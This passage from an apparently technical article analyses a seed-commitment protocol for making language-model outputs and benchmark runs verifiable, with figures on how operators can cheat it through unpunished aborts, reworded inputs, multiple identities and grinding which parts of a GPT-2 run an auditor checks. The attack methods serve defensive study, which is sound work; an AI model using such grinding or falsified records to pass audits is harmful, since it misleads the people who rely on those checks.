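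| Unpunished aborts | Promoting a 1% verdict | Promoting a 20% verdict | Suppressing a 20% verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 9.6% | 89.3% | practically 0% |

Four tolerated failures give the insurer the same 67.2% rejection rate as five secret draws did without any protocol.

The best defence is to keep the seed after a failure. A crash doesn't justify a new one, because the operator still has R, C and the receipt and can restart the same draw. On a deterministic engine, every restart produces the same answer. On an ordinary server, rounding can make the restarted text diverge, so each restart gives the operator a small chance of a different answer.

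An operator can also refuse to deliver anything. Lim and Yong leave refusal to the service's own policy, and suggest that the service tie every retry to the original request and record missed deadlines. If an insurer had to pay any claim it hadn't answered by the deadline, it would gain nothing by withholding a decision.

Where no such default exists, the failure rate in the public log limits how far an operator can shift the outcomes. Let $a$ be the average number of aborts per request. An operator promoting a verdict makes $1+a$ draws per request on average, so it delivers that verdict in a fraction $p(1+a)$ of cases. An operator suppressing the verdict can reduce that fraction to $p - a(1-p)$. With one abort per 100 requests, the insurer could raise its overall rejection rate from 20% to 20.2% or lower it to 19.2%. But it could use all of those aborts on its largest claims, so the log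 should also let an auditor compare failure rates between large and small claims.

### New wording, new names and collusion

The protocol fixes the input before the seed exists, so the operator gains nothing by preparing several wordings. A client can still ask again in different words. This is harmless in ordinary conversation, but a claimant who may reword a claim ten times gets ten draws. Tying the seed to the case number rather than the text wouldn't solve this, because even a small change in wording can change the answer under the same seed. The insurer has to freeze the text of the claim and log any genuine correction as a new version.

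People can also get extra draws by using several identities. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a dataset of 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, whose owner must reveal 100 chosen at random. With one commitment, the owner has a 35% chance of revealing no bad items. If the owner secretly registers five versions of the dataset, for example with the items in a different order, the chance that at least one version reveals no bad items is 88%. With 50 bad items, five versions raise the chance only from 0.45% to 2.2%.

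Their remedy is to give every commitment a name, consisting of the owner's key, a series and a number in that series. Each server accepts only one commitment per name. The auditor decides in advance which name and which servers count, then queries those servers directly for what they hold. An owner who dislikes the selection therefore can't hide it by withholding the receipts and blaming a server. But a real failure at one server also makes the audit fail, and in one test with a public beacon relay, only 39 of 70 registrations went through at all three servers.

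Anyone can create as many keys as they like, so the rule works only if each key belongs to a person or organisation that others can identify. Otherwise, a company that wants to publish a conversation in which its model praises its product can open 100 accounts, make one honest draw with each and publish the best. If the company is both client and operator, it doesn't need the accounts, because it can choose R and C together to get any seed it likes. A beacon prevents it from choosing the seed this way, but preventing the 100 draws still requires control over identities.

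### Grinding the audit instead of the answer

An operator may also grind the choice of which parts of its work a verifier checks, which lets incorrect computation pass. This differs from grinding the seed, where the operator computes every result correctly and chooses among them.

Fabricating records, which Lim and Yong warn about in partial proofs, is an attack of this kind. To test it, they falsified one intermediate result in an honest run of GPT-2, which invalidated two of the 25 chunks that could be sampled. The attacker then kept changing the false result until the sample missed both chunks. With ten chunks in the sample, the check should catch the fraud 65% of the time, but the attacker needed only 3.0 attempts on average over 200 trials, and at most 16. The average search takes less than a twentieth of a second because the attacker doesn't have to rerun the model. When the sample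 came from outside challenges and the attacker couldn't change the record, the check missed the fraud 33.9% of the time, close to the predicted 35%.

Seed grinding is slower because each attempt requires generating a new draw, at least up to the words that decide the verdict. This is no obstacle for an insurer that needs five draws on average.

The defense against each attack needs its own random value, at a different time. The value for the seed must arrive after the operator has fixed the input and before it makes the draw. The value for the audit must arrive after the operator has sealed its record of the draw. If one beacon value served both purposes, the operator would know during the draw which parts of the record it could safely falsify.

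Wang and colleagues use verifiable random functions in VeriLLM to select the computers that do the work and the intermediate results that others check. This random selection makes the checks harder to evade, but it doesn't show that the delivered text was the operator's first draw.

### Applying the protocol to a benchmark run

Take a developer that wants to report a coding agent's pass@1 from ten draws on each of 500 tasks. It commits to the model, prompts, tasks, grader, number of draws and stopping rule, and registers the commitment under a name that readers can predict, such as the model's version, the benchmark and "run 1". The next suitable beacon value $B$ then fixes the seed for draw $j$ on task $i$:

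$$s_{ij} = H(B \,\|\, \text{commitment} \,\|\, i \,\|\, j)$$

The developer makes the 5,000 draws, seals the outputs and grades, and waits for a second beacon value, which selects the draws that an outside evaluator will replay. Karamuk and colleagues' software can seal 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds.

The developer may have run the benchmark in private many times before. Those runs can't replace the official one, because nobody knew the official seeds then. To raise the published score by two points, the developer would have to change 100 of the 5,000 results from failure to success. An evaluator who replays 150 randomly chosen draws, 3% of the total, has about a 95% chance of checking at least one of the altered results.

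A developer could still register ten runs under different names, so readers should accept only the name they expected, or ask the servers for a complete list of registered runs. An interrupted run has to resume with the same seeds.

The seeds control only the model's randomness. A coding agent also depends on tools that may time out and web pages that may change, so the developer has to record what the tools returned, and the evaluator has to replay the draws with those records. If the grader is a language model, it needs a fixed seed too. The protocol also can't stop a developer from using its private runs to tune the prompt on the test questions.
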